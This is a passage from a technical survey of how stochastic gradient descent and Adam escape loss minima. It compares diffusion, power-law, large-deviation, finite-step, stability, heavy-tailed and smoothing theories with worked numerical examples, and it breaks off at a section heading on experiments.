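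$$K = \frac{s\,\Delta L}{D_a} + \frac{(1-s)\,\Delta L}{D_b} = \left(\frac{s}{H_a}+\frac{1-s}{|H_b|}\right)\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}.$$

The factor in front follows from the same two steps as in Kramers' derivation. The number of runs in the basin is $P(a)\sqrt{2\pi D_a/H_a}$, which equals $P(a)\sqrt{\pi\eta/B}$ because the curvature cancels. The flow over the top is $P(a)\,D_b/\sqrt{\pi\eta/B}$ times the exponential factor. Dividing the first by the second gives the mean escape time:

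$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{|H_b|}\;e^{K}.$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the batch size is 100 and the curvature is 10 at the minimum and −10 at the saddle. The noise strength is 0.005 at both, so the value of $s$ makes no difference. For a barrier of 0.1, the exponent is 20 and the escape time is about 300 million units of training time, or 3 billion steps. For a barrier of 0.01, the exponent is 2 and the formula gives 46 steps, but this estimate is unreliable because the weak-noise assumption requires an exponent above about 6. In this example, the barrier must therefore be at least 0.03, which takes about 2,500 steps to cross. A run of a million steps can be expected to cross barriers of up to about 0.06.

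With $s=1/2$, halving the curvature at the minimum while keeping the barrier at 0.1 raises the exponent from 20 to 30 and makes the escape take 22,000 times longer. In Kramers' one-parameter formula, the same change lengthens the escape by a factor of only 1.4, because the curvature appears outside the exponential.

With many parameters, the Hessian determinants in the Eyring–Kramers law cancel too. Because the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature there, runs spread equally far in every direction, with variance $\eta/2B$, and occupy the same volume in a wide basin as in a narrow one. This removes the enormous factor that a million small differences in curvature could produce under constant noise. But the cancellation requires the noise to be very nearly proportional to the curvature. *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues, 2023)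 describes a finding by Feng and Tu that the parameters vary less along flat directions than along steep ones. Either the noise falls off faster than the curvature, or the runs had not had time to spread along the flat directions. In both cases the cancellation is incomplete, and over a million directions the remaining factor could still be large.

The fraction $s$ is the weakest part of the formula. Xie and colleagues describe it only as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. In the double well $L=\tfrac14(q^2-1)^2$, a natural point to switch between the two noise levels is where the curvature changes sign, at $q\approx0.58$. The loss there is 44% of the way up the barrier, so $s$ would be 0.44. But if the noise were proportional to the size of the curvature along the whole path, it would be zero at that point, the integral would be infinite and no run could cross. The proportionality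 can therefore hold only near the minimum and the saddle.

There is also a problem at the saddle, where the curvature in the escape direction is negative. A variance cannot be negative, so $C\approx H/B$ must fail there. Xie and colleagues use the absolute value of the curvature instead, but the coin argument gives no reason for the noise to have that strength. Their formula is better justified when $s$ is close to 1, because then only the noise near the minimum matters.

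### Curvature against the loss gap

The formula gives the long-run odds between two basins separated by one saddle. As under constant noise, these odds equal the ratio of the two escape times. The factor $2\pi/|H_b|$ cancels because it depends only on the shared saddle.

Let basin 1 be the sharper one, with curvature $H_1$ greater than $H_2$, and let its minimum be lower by a loss gap $g$. If the barrier out of basin 2 has height $\Delta L$, the barrier out of basin 1 has height $\Delta L+g$. With $s$ near 1, SGD spends more time in the sharper, lower basin only if

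$$\frac{\Delta L+g}{H_1} > \frac{\Delta L}{H_2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad g > \Delta L\left(\frac{H_1}{H_2}-1\right).$$

At a barrier of 0.1, a 1% difference in curvature therefore outweighs any loss gap below 0.001. If basin 1 is twice as sharp as basin 2, its minimum must be lower than basin 2's by more than the barrier out of basin 2. Smaller values of $s$ lower this threshold. If the saddle and the sharper minimum have similar curvature, the right-hand side is multiplied by $s$.

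This condition does not depend on the learning rate or the batch size. Under constant noise, SGD always spends most of its time in the lower minimum once the noise is weak enough. Here, weakening the noise increases the share of time SGD spends in the basin it already favours, but never changes which basin that is. If the favoured basin is the flatter one, larger batches therefore increase the share of time SGD spends there in the long run. As under constant noise, they also make SGD take exponentially longer to reach this long-run behaviour.

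In a realistic run, the preference for a flatter basin is limited by the highest barrier the run can cross, which is 0.06 for the million-step run above. With that barrier, a basin with curvature 10 has an escape exponent of 12, and a neighbouring basin with curvature 12 and the same loss has an exponent of 10. The long-run odds are therefore $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, in favour of the flatter basin. Giving the sharper basin a loss advantage of 0.001 reduces the odds only to 6.3 to 1, and it would need an advantage of 0.012 to make them even. So even when runs do cross between the basins, the odds depend on barrier height divided by curvature, and a small loss gap changes them only slightly.

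### Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that gives each parameter its own learning rate by dividing each step by the root-mean-square of that parameter's recent gradients. *Adaptive Inertia* (Xie et al., 2020) analyses how Adam escapes from minima.

The exponent follows from the SGD result. Near a minimum the gradients are almost all noise, so their root-mean-square is about $\sqrt{H/B}$ in a direction with curvature $H$. Dividing by it turns the learning rate into $\eta\sqrt{B/H}$, and the noise strength $\eta H/2B$ becomes $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\sqrt{H/B}$. The escape time then grows as

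$$\exp\!\left[\frac{2\sqrt{B}\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{H_a}}+\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{|H_b|}}\right)\right].$$

The square roots weaken the effect of both batch size and curvature. Quadrupling the batch doubles the exponent under Adam but quadruples it under SGD. In the earlier example, halving the curvature at the minimum made escape 22,000 times slower. If Adam's learning rate is set so that the exponent also starts at 20, the same change makes escape only 63 times slower. The loss gap that a 1% difference in curvature can outweigh also halves, to 0.0005 at a barrier of 0.1.

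*Adaptive Inertia* therefore concludes that adaptive learning rates are good at leaving saddles but poor at selecting flat minima, and that momentum matters little for leaving sharp minima. The last point is compatible with the tenfold rise in effective temperature that ordinary momentum can cause. Ordinary momentum adds up past gradients, whereas Adam averages them with weights that sum to one, so Adam's momentum does not enlarge the steps in the same way.

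The derivation is also weak because Adam rescales individual parameters, while the formula uses curvatures along the Hessian's eigenvectors, which usually mix many parameters. The two match only if the Hessian is nearly diagonal. *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization of Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this type of analysis to compare Adam with a variant called InvAdam, and leaves the coefficient $s$ unspecified.

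### Noise proportional to the loss

In the formula of Xie and colleagues the noise depends on position only through the curvature. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, find a second dependence for networks that train on squared errors. Let $f_i$ be the network's output on example $i$ and $y_i$ the correct answer, so that the loss on the example is $\ell_i=\tfrac12(f_i-y_i)^2$. Its gradient is $(f_i-y_i)\nabla f_i$, and therefore

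$$\nabla\ell_i\,\nabla\ell_i^{\top} = 2\,\ell_i\,\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^{\top} .$$

Mori and colleagues then assume that the size of an example's error is unrelated to how its output responds to the parameters. This lets them replace the average of the product by the product of the averages. The average of $\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}$ accounts for the large eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimum, and they treat it as constant throughout the basin. The result is

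$$C(\theta) \approx \frac{2L(\theta)}{B}\,H, \qquad D(\theta)\approx\frac{\eta\,L(\theta)}{B}\,H .$$

Noise and curvature are still aligned, but the noise grows in proportion to the loss as a run climbs.

The earlier result $C\approx H/B$ is the special case $L=1/2$. Squared error is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a bell curve with variance one, so the coin argument applies when the errors have variance one, which makes the average loss 1/2. When the errors are smaller, $C$ falls below $H/B$ in proportion to the average loss.

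Mori and colleagues measured the noise in a fully connected network and a convolutional network, both trained on images with squared loss. The noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on, when the response of the outputs was still changing.

To find the escape rate, they change the clock. Let a new time $u$ advance by $L(\theta)\,dt$ during each interval $dt$ of training time, so that it runs fast where the loss is high. One unit of $u$ takes $1/L$ units of training time. In that time the gradient moves the parameters by $-\nabla L/L$, which is $-\nabla\log L$, and the noise contributes a covariance of $2\eta H/B$. The loss has dropped out of the noise:

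$$d\theta = -\nabla \log L(\theta)\,du + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta H}{B}}\;dW .$$

By the new clock, SGD moves with constant noise on a landscape whose height is the logarithm of the loss, and Kramers' method applies again. Write $L_a$ and $L_b$ for the loss at the minimum and at the saddle, and $h$ for the curvature at the minimum in the escape direction. The barrier is now $\log(L_b/L_a)$ and the noise strength along the path is $\eta h/B$. The exponential of their ratio is a power:

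$$e^{-\frac{B}{\eta h}\log(L_b/L_a)} = \left(\frac{L_b}{L_a}\right)^{-B/(\eta h)} .$$

The remaining factors come from curvature and from the change of clock. On the logarithmic landscape, each curvature is the original one divided by the loss at that point. Let $h_b$ be the negative curvature of the original loss at the saddle. The one-parameter formula then has the factor $\sqrt{h|h_b|/(L_aL_b)}/2\pi$. Converting back to training time multiplies it by $L_a$, because a run spends nearly all its time near the minimum, and this leaves an extra factor of $(L_b/L_a)^{-1/2}$. Every sideways direction with appreciable curvature works the other way. The logarithmic landscape is flatter there at the saddle than at the minimum, so the pass is wider and the rate gains a factor of $(L_b/L_a)^{1/2}$. If $n$ now stands for the number of such directions, including the escape direction, the rate is

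$$r \approx \frac{\sqrt{h\,|h_b|}}{2\pi}\left(\frac{L_b}{L_a}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta h}+1-\frac n2\right)} .$$

When the barrier is low relative to the loss at the minimum, the power law reduces to the exponential law. $\log(L_b/L_a)$ is then approximately $\Delta L/L_a$, and the main factor becomes $e^{-\Delta L/D}$, where $D=\eta hL_a/B$ is the noise strength at the minimum. With the settings used above and a loss of 0.5 at the minimum, $D$ is again 0.005. A barrier of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.6, so $L_b/L_a$ is 1.2. With one parameter, the power law gives about 570 million steps instead of 3 billion, because the noise is 20% stronger at the top of the barrier than at the minimum.

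The laws give very different escape times when the loss at the minimum is low. If that loss is 0.05 and the barrier is still 0.1, the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum is 3, and the main factor in the power law's escape time rises from about $10^8$ to about $5\times10^{47}$. The formula of Xie and colleagues depends on the loss only through the barrier height, so it still gives 3 billion steps. Under the power law, a run of a million steps is likely to cross only if the loss at the saddle is at most about 13% above the loss at the minimum.

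At zero loss the ratio is infinite and escape stops. This is consistent with the absence of minibatch noise when a network fits every example perfectly. Mori and colleagues point out that the usual exponential formula wrongly predicts some escape even there. The new clock also stops at zero loss, since it advances at a rate equal to the loss. They add a tiny constant to the loss to keep the mathematics defined.

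The power law also restores some influence to the loss gap, because the lower of two minima is the quieter one. If two basins have equal curvature, the loss at the saddle cancels in the long-run odds, and what matters is the ratio of the two losses. With $B/(\eta h)=100$, a minimum with 1% less loss is favoured by about 2.7 to 1, whether the losses are near 0.5 or near 0.05. But curvature still competes with loss. Leaving aside the smaller terms in the power, the sharper and lower basin wins only if

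$$\log\frac{L_2}{L_1} > \left(\frac{h_1}{h_2}-1\right)\log\frac{L_b}{L_2} .$$

This is the earlier condition with each loss replaced by its logarithm. When $L_2$ is 0.5 and the loss at the saddle is 0.6, a 1% difference in curvature outweighs a loss gap of up to 0.0009, almost the same as before.

Mori and colleagues also infer from the term $n/2$ that a minimum is unstable if it has more than $2(B/(\eta h)+1)$ steep directions, because the power changes sign at that number. In the example, the limit would be 202 directions. But they derive the formula for very small $\eta/B$, where $B/(\eta h)$ is far larger than $n/2$. The sign changes only where the two are about equal, so the exact limit is an extrapolation.

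Language models use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, instead of squared error. Mori and colleagues found that the noise was still roughly proportional to this loss in the middle of training, though less clearly, and closer to the square of the loss when the loss was very low. This is because when the memorising network gives the correct answer probability $1-\varepsilon$, for small $\varepsilon$, both the loss and the gradient with respect to the output are about $\varepsilon$, so the squared gradient is about $\varepsilon^2$. With noise of strength $cL^2$, where $c$ is a constant, the integral for the exponent gives $(1/L_a-1/L_b)/c$, which grows even faster than the logarithm as the loss at the minimum falls. Pretraining on text rarely gets near this regime, because the next word is often too unpredictable for the loss to approach zero.

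### Jumps that go only one way

Under all these formulas, crossings can happen in both directions, even if one is much rarer than the other. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L_2-regularized linear DNNs*, prove that the return crossing has probability zero in one family of networks. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear units in between. The task is matrix completion, filling in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. The loss is the squared error on the known entries plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights.

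The minima differ in rank, the number of independent patterns that the completed table combines. A table whose rank is too low cannot fit the known entries, while one whose rank is too high fits them but usually fills the gaps wrongly. Gradient descent can get stuck at a minimum whose rank is too high.

A chain of three single weights, all equal to $w$, shows how a pattern can disappear for good. The chain's output is $w^3$ and the correct answer is $y>0$. One step of SGD changes each weight by

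$$-\eta\left[w^2(w^3-y)+2\lambda w\right].$$

When $w$ is small, the data pull it up with strength about $w^2y$ and the penalty pulls it towards zero with strength $2\lambda w$, so the penalty's pull is stronger whenever $w$ is below $2\lambda/y$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and answers no larger than 1, every possible minibatch shrinks a positive weight that is already below 0.02. Minibatch noise cannot reverse this, because it comes from the data term and shrinks as $w$ does. With two weights, the pull of the data is about $wy$, which exceeds the penalty's pull at any small $w$ if $y$ exceeds $2\lambda$. The theorem therefore requires at least three weight matrices.

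For each rank $r$, Wang and Jacot define a region $S_r$ that contains all minima of rank $r$ or less and none of higher rank. In this region, the weights are bounded, neighbouring weight matrices have nearly the same singular values (the strengths of the patterns they pass on), and all but $r$ of those values are close to zero. If $\lambda$ is small enough, and the learning rate is small enough for that $\lambda$, a run inside $S_r$ never leaves. A run that starts anywhere outside $S_r$ eventually enters it with probability one, provided $r$ is at least 1.

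SGD enters this region through a long, unlikely sequence of draws. Each step draws one known entry at random. If all the draws for $T$ steps happen to come from the same $r$ columns of the table, the penalty shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero. The required $T$ is of order $1/(\lambda\eta)$, times a logarithm, and the probability of such a sequence is at least $(r/d)^T$, where $d$ is the smaller side of the table. For a table of two rows and two columns, with $r=1$, penalty strength $\lambda=0.01$, learning rate $\eta=0.1$ and a logarithmic factor of 10, $T$ is 5,000 and the bound is about $10^{-1505}$. Wang and Jacot concede that the wait can be extremely long. But this is only a lower bound on the probability, and they saw jumps within a few thousand steps with far larger penalties and learning rates.

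This is equivalent to setting one of the two escape rates in the two-basin rate equation to zero, which makes the long-run odds infinite whatever the loss gap. SGD ends up in $S_1$, with a rank of at most one, even when fitting the data requires a higher rank and the loss in $S_1$ is higher. Wang and Jacot therefore recommend training long enough to lose the surplus patterns but stopping before losing the useful ones. They also argue that their result is evidence against the usual diffusion approximations, because constant Gaussian noise always leaves some chance of jumping back and favours minima with lower loss.

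The proof that runs reach $S_r$ depends on drawing entries independently, with repeats allowed. Most training code instead shuffles the data and uses every example once in each pass, or epoch. An entire jump would then have to fit within one epoch, which Wang and Jacot say may be impossible for some problems. The sampling method also affects the diffusion theories. Adhikari and colleagues find that sampling without repeats changes both the noise and the effective loss landscape, which determine which regions SGD occupies in the long run.

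## Theories that do not assume small Gaussian steps

Most of the escape formulas so far treat SGD as a diffusion, so they assume small steps, Gaussian noise and a limited training time. Theorists have dropped these assumptions one at a time, and the resulting theories disagree about whether barrier height affects escape.

### The cost of an unlikely path

Suppose the minibatch noise in one parameter is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss has a gradient of 0.5. To avoid drifting downhill, the run needs noise that averages 0.5 uphill, so three quarters of the draws must point uphill. The probability of this over $n$ draws shrinks roughly as $e^{-0.131n}$, compared with $e^{-0.125n}$ for Gaussian noise of the same variance. The two rates are close, but the difference in the exponent adds up over the many steps of an escape.

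Large-deviation theory constructs escape times from rates like these. Let $\ell(\theta,v)$ be the rate, per step, at which the chance of moving from $\theta$ with average velocity $v$ falls. One unit of training time contains $1/\eta$ steps, so the probability of following a path $\varphi(t)$ is about

$$e^{-\mathcal S/\eta}, \qquad \mathcal S=\int \ell(\varphi,\dot\varphi)\,dt .$$

The quasi-potential from one point to another is the lowest action $\mathcal S$ of any path between them, over paths of any duration. For Gaussian noise with the same variance $c$ in every direction, $\mathcal S$ is the action that underlies Kramers' formula divided by $c$, so the lowest action for climbing a barrier of height $\Delta L$ is $2\Delta L/c$.

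For the ±1 noise, the exponent for the most likely climb up a slope of 0.5 is 22% larger than the Gaussian formula gives, so an exponent of 20 becomes 24.4 and the escape takes about 80 times longer. On a slope of 0.9, the exponent is nearly four times the Gaussian one. On a slope of 1 or more it is infinite, because even an unbroken series of uphill draws cannot outweigh the gradient. The error persists with larger batches. They make typical fluctuations more nearly Gaussian, but climbing a given slope still requires the same imbalance in the examples drawn. A diffusion approximation can therefore give the wrong exponent even at a tiny learning rate.

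### Which minimum SGD visits most

Hu and colleagues analyzed the diffusion approximation in their 2019 paper on the quasi-potential. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues prove results for the discrete steps in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024). They avoid the diffusion because the time it takes to reach its long-run distribution grows exponentially as the learning rate falls, and the approximation theorems cover only a much shorter period.

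Each connected set $i$ of points where the gradient is zero has an energy $E_i$, and SGD's long-run share of time near that set is about $e^{-E_i/\eta}$, up to a common factor. To define $E_i$, consider every way of drawing one arrow out of each other set so that following the arrows always leads to $i$. Each arrow is weighted by the quasi-potential from its start to its end, and $E_i$ is the smallest possible total weight. With two basins A and B and one saddle, the quasi-potential from the saddle down to A is zero, so the energy of A is the quasi-potential from B up to the saddle. A basin therefore has low energy when the other basins are easy to leave.

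SGD spends all but an exponentially small fraction of its time near the sets with the lowest energy, which are always minima. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, the energy is $2L_i/c$ plus a constant, so SGD spends the most time near the minimum with the lowest loss. If the noise strength varies, SGD can spend more time near a higher minimum. Suppose minimum A is lower than minimum B. The barrier out of A is 0.12 and the noise strength there is 0.01, while the barrier out of B is 0.10 and the noise strength there is 0.005. Dividing each barrier by its noise strength gives exponents of 12 for leaving A and 20 for leaving B, so SGD spends $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as long near B as near A.

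Azizian and colleagues also examine noise that grows with the loss, as Mori and colleagues found in trained networks. For a given minimum, the energies of all the other sets then rise in inverse proportion to its curvature, but only logarithmically with its depth. They conclude that flatness affects the long-run odds more than depth does.

Their theorem determines only the exponent. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, however small, it leaves the odds uncertain by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\eta}$, which can obscure the effect of the Hessian determinants in the Eyring–Kramers law. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) uses an older result by Hwang to argue that SGD prefers the flatter of minima with equal energy. This seems to need more than their theorem provides, since the preference lies within that uncertainty. Their theorem also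 requires some noise in every direction at every point, so it does not apply to a network that fits its training data perfectly.

### The time to reach the lowest minimum

Long-run odds do not measure how long a run takes to find the best minimum. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* that this takes about $e^{E/\eta}$ steps on average, where $E$ depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point.

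A function of two parameters with three minima in a row illustrates the result. A run starts at the middle minimum, with the global minimum on one side. On the other side is a third minimum, deeper than the middle one, that acts as a trap. The mean time to reach the global minimum depends on the loss at the pass leading to it minus the loss at the bottom of the trap, rather than on the climb from the middle minimum to that pass.

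The mean escape time does not depend on the height of the pass into the trap. If that pass is the higher of the two, raising it makes runs less likely to fall into the trap but lengthens the time they take to get out by the same factor, so the trap's contribution to the mean stays the same. As in Berglund's three-well example, the runs that fall in can make the mean far longer than the escape time of a typical run.

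Azizian and colleagues ran SGD 500 times at each of several learning rates. The logarithm of the mean number of steps was nearly linear in $1/\eta$. A line with the predicted slope explained 97% of the variation, while the best-fitting line explained 99%. The step counts clustered around two values, roughly corresponding to the direct route and the detour through the trap.

If all local minima are global, the energy $E$ is zero for every starting point and the time is no longer exponential in $1/\eta$. Azizian and colleagues cite proofs that all local minima are global in networks with a hidden layer that has at least as many units as there are training examples. Language models train on trillions of words, and their layers are far narrower than this condition requires.

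### Steps of finite length

Both results by Azizian and colleagues hold for sufficiently small learning rates. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, instead solve the discrete update exactly in a parabolic basin. With one parameter, curvature $h$ and noise variance $c$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2c$. Once the variance $v$ has settled, it satisfies $v=(1-\eta h)^2v+\eta^2c$, and therefore

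$$v=\frac{\eta c}{h\,(2-\eta h)} .$$

The diffusion approximation gives a variance of $\eta c/2h$. This is close to the true variance when $\eta h$ is small, but the true variance is twice as large at $\eta h=1$ and ten times as large at $\eta h=1.8$. Discrete steps therefore carry a run further up the basin walls than the diffusion would, most of all in the sharpest directions.

Liu and colleagues carry this correction over to the escape formula of Xie and colleagues. The exponent becomes

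$$\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s\,(1-\eta H_a/2)}{H_a}+\frac{1-s}{|H_b|}\right),$$

where $s$ is again the fraction of the barrier that a run climbs with the noise found at the minimum. In the earlier example, the learning rate was 0.1, the batch size 100, both curvatures had size 10, and a barrier of 0.1 took 3 billion steps to cross. There $\eta H_a$ is 1. With $s=1/2$ the exponent drops from 20 to 15, and the escape takes about 15 million steps. With $s$ close to 1 it takes only about 100,000.

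To test the correction, Liu and colleagues multiplied the whole loss by a constant. The barrier and the curvatures grow by the same factor, so the exponent of Xie and colleagues stays the same, and so should the escape rate divided by the curvature at the saddle. In the experiments this ratio rose as the loss grew. The corrected formula also gives a rising ratio, which matched the measurements after being multiplied by a fitted constant.

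The test isolates the effect of step length only if the noise covariance stays equal to $H/B$. In ordinary minibatch training, multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every gradient by ten and the noise covariance by a hundred. This is identical to multiplying the learning rate by ten, and even the diffusion approximation then predicts faster escape.

### Minima too sharp for the step size

When $\eta h$ is above 2, the variance in the formula is not finite, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. At $\eta h=2.2$, the distance grows by 20% per step, so a displacement of one millionth reaches 1 in 76 steps, whatever the height of the barrier. Momentum raises the limit on $\eta h$, but Liu and colleagues show that it always stays below 4.

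Wu and colleagues (2018) studied learning rate and batch size from this point of view, known as dynamical stability. Minibatches make the condition stricter. Suppose a network fits all its examples at a minimum, so there is no noise at that point, but half the examples have curvature 2 there and half have curvature 18. The average is 10, and gradient descent is stable for learning rates up to 0.2. SGD instead multiplies the squared distance, on average, by

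$$(1-\eta h)^2+\frac{\eta^2V}{B},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the curvature across examples, here 64. At a learning rate of 0.15 and a batch size of 1, every step multiplies the distance by 0.7 or by −1.7. The average factor for the squared distance is 1.69, and a displacement of one millionth typically reaches 1 in about 160 steps. With batches of 4, the factor falls to 0.61 and the minimum is stable.

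If SGD starts exactly at a minimum with zero loss, it stays there, as the power law of Mori and colleagues implies. But if the minimum is unstable, even the slightest displacement grows. The stability calculation does not predict where SGD goes next. It may cross into another basin or settle in a flatter part of the same one.

Under cross-entropy loss, SGD can stay in a stable region even with large steps once the loss is low enough. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) bounds the probability that a single step takes SGD out of this region. At low loss $L$, the bound falls exponentially in $B/(\eta L^{3/2})$, so an exit becomes much less likely as the loss drops. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (2026) bounds the probability that SGD ever leaves after the loss has fallen below a threshold, and a low enough threshold makes this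 probability arbitrarily small.

### Heavy-tailed noise

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that minibatch noise follows a heavy-tailed α-stable distribution, in which the chance of a value larger than $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$. The tail index $\alpha$ is below 2, so the variance is infinite. At $\alpha=2$ the distribution is Gaussian.

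Such noise lets a run jump out of a basin in one step. Let $a$ be the distance from the minimum to the edge. A step covers the learning rate times the noise, so the chance that it covers more than $a$ is proportional to $(\eta/a)^{\alpha}$. The expected number of steps before a jump out therefore grows as $(a/\eta)^{\alpha}$. Smaller jumps don't accumulate, because the gradient brings the run back after each one. The continuous version that Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019), in *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, describe has a mean exit time of

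$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{a}{\epsilon}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for weak noise of size $\epsilon$. With $\alpha=1.2$, a half-width of 1 and noise of size 0.01, this is about 150 units of training time. A basin twice as wide holds the run 2.3 times as long. Making the barrier ten times as high changes nothing.

Şimşekli and colleagues find that the long-run odds of SGD being in one basin rather than a neighboring one equal the ratio of their widths raised to the power $\alpha$, where each width is the distance from the minimum to the shared edge. The difference in loss between the two minima does not affect these odds. With $\alpha = 1.2$, SGD spends about 2.3 times as long in a basin that is twice as wide as its neighbor, even if the neighbor is much deeper.

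Nguyen and colleagues prove that discrete steps reproduce the exit times of the continuous model if the learning rate is small enough. The permitted learning rate shrinks as the time horizon or the number of parameters grows, so the guarantee is weakest for long runs of large networks.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, limits the size of each jump. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) shows that the exit time is still a power of $1/\eta$, but the power now depends on $J$, the minimum number of jumps needed to escape. When $J$ is more than one, the jumps must come within about $1/\eta$ steps of each other, before the gradient pulls the run back. Each extra jump multiplies the waiting time by $\eta^{-(\alpha-1)}$. At $\alpha=1.2$, halving the learning rate makes a one-jump escape 2.3 times slower and a three-jump escape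 3 times slower. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) builds on exit results of this kind to describe movement among many minima.

Whether minibatch noise has such tails depends on how one measures it. Şimşekli and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on images and estimated tail indices far below 2, between 1.0 and 1.2 for most of the networks trained on colour photographs. Larger batches barely changed the estimates. But for each estimate, they pooled the noise from all parameters and all minibatches and treated it as a sample from a single distribution.

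Xie and colleagues object that pooling the noise across parameters creates the heavy tail. Suppose the noise in every parameter is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of the parameters and 100 for the rest. The pooled noise has a standard deviation of about 10, yet about one entry in 300 is beyond 100 in size. A single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 would almost never produce a value that large. In a small network, Xie and colleagues found nearly Gaussian noise across minibatches, but the same kind of network showed heavy tails across parameters. They also note that real gradient noise is finite, so its variance cannot be infinite.

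*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) tested the distribution of gradients separately across parameters and across iterations. It found power-law tails across parameters. Across iterations, the gradients of 66.8% of the parameters in one model passed as Gaussian, none followed a power law, and the remaining third fit neither description. Escape depends on how the noise in a given direction varies from one step to the next, so the results across iterations count against single large jumps as the usual way out of a basin.

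Heavy tails can also arise in the parameters, through the same mechanism as instability. Take the minimum with curvatures 2 and 18 at a learning rate of 0.12. Each step now multiplies the distance by 0.76 or by −1.16. The distance shrinks on average, but several draws of −1.16 in a row make it grow exponentially for a while. If the examples also disagree slightly about where the minimum lies, the run never settles completely, and the probability that its distance exceeds $x$ falls as $x^{-3}$. The exponent is 3 because the cube of the multiplier's absolute value averages one. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) demonstrates this with a one-parameter linear regression on Gaussian data. The predicted power is about 2.9, and over ten million steps the power law looked like the best fit, although a statistical test could not rule out a log-normal distribution.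 Such excursions can be long even though no single gradient is extreme, and the 2022 measurements do not exclude them.

### Descent on a smoothed loss

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) offer an account in which SGD may never meet a narrow barrier at all. Split each update into a noiseless step followed by a random kick, and let $y_k=\theta_k-\eta\nabla L(\theta_k)$ be the position before the kick. The next such position is

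$$y_{k+1}=y_k-\eta\,\xi_k-\eta\,\nabla L(y_k-\eta\,\xi_k).$$

If the noise has the same distribution everywhere, SGD behaves on average like gradient descent on the loss averaged over all the points a noise kick might reach. This smooths the loss landscape over a distance of about one kick.

For example, a broad valley might have regular ripples, with neighbouring dips 0.1 apart. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, a typical kick is 0.05. Averaging then reduces the ripples to 0.7% of their height, and the run moves down the valley almost as if they were absent. Halving the learning rate or quadrupling the batch size would leave 29% of their height. Ripples with a spacing of 1 keep 95% of their height at the original settings. Smoothing can therefore explain how SGD passes small, closely spaced minima without an exponentially long wait, but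 it hardly lowers a barrier many kicks wide. The averaged loss is only an approximation, because minibatch noise changes with position.

### How the predictions differ

The easiest way to compare the theories is to change the height or width of one basin. Doubling the height at a fixed width doubles every curvature, while doubling the width at a fixed height divides every curvature by four. The entries below are for one parameter, and those for heavy tails use a tail index of 1.2 and measure time in steps. Batch size has so little effect in the heavy-tailed case because averaging reduces α-stable noise more slowly than Gaussian noise.

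| Theory | Twice as high | Twice as wide | Batch size doubled | Learning rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant Gaussian noise | exponent doubles | same exponent, time ×4 | exponent doubles | exponent doubles |
| Noise proportional to curvature | same exponent | exponent ×4 | exponent doubles | exponent doubles |
| Heavy tails | no change | time ×2.3 | time ×1.15 | time ×2.3 |
| Linear instability | less stable | more stable | more stable if curvature varies across examples | more stable, if already near the limit |
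| Smoothed loss | remaining barrier doubles | smoothing removes less | kick shrinks by 29% | kick halves |

For basins of a fixed shape, noise proportional to curvature resembles heavy-tailed noise in that escape time depends on the basin's width but not its height. This is because the barrier height divided by the curvature is roughly the square of the width. Escape time depends exponentially on the width when noise is proportional to curvature, but only as a modest power of it under heavy tails. Finite steps make height matter again, because a taller basin of the same width is sharper, and the correction by Liu and colleagues then shortens the escape. Changing the batch size is a better way to distinguish the theories. Doubling it increases an escape time of $e^{10}$ to $e^{20}$ under either Gaussian theory, but lengthens the escape by only 15% under heavy tails.

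A small difference in loss between minima also matters little in theories based on instability or smoothing. SGD leaves an unstable minimum no matter how low its loss is. Smoothing replaces the loss at each minimum with an average over its surroundings, so a deep but narrow minimum can have the same effect as a shallow one.

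## Escape times measured in small systems

To test an escape law, researchers must time many escapes from the same basin at different settings. So far they have done this with test functions of a few parameters and with networks of fewer than ten thousand parameters. The measured times mostly follow the predicted curves, but several experiments would have produced the same curves even if no run had crossed a barrier.

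### Networks with ten hidden units

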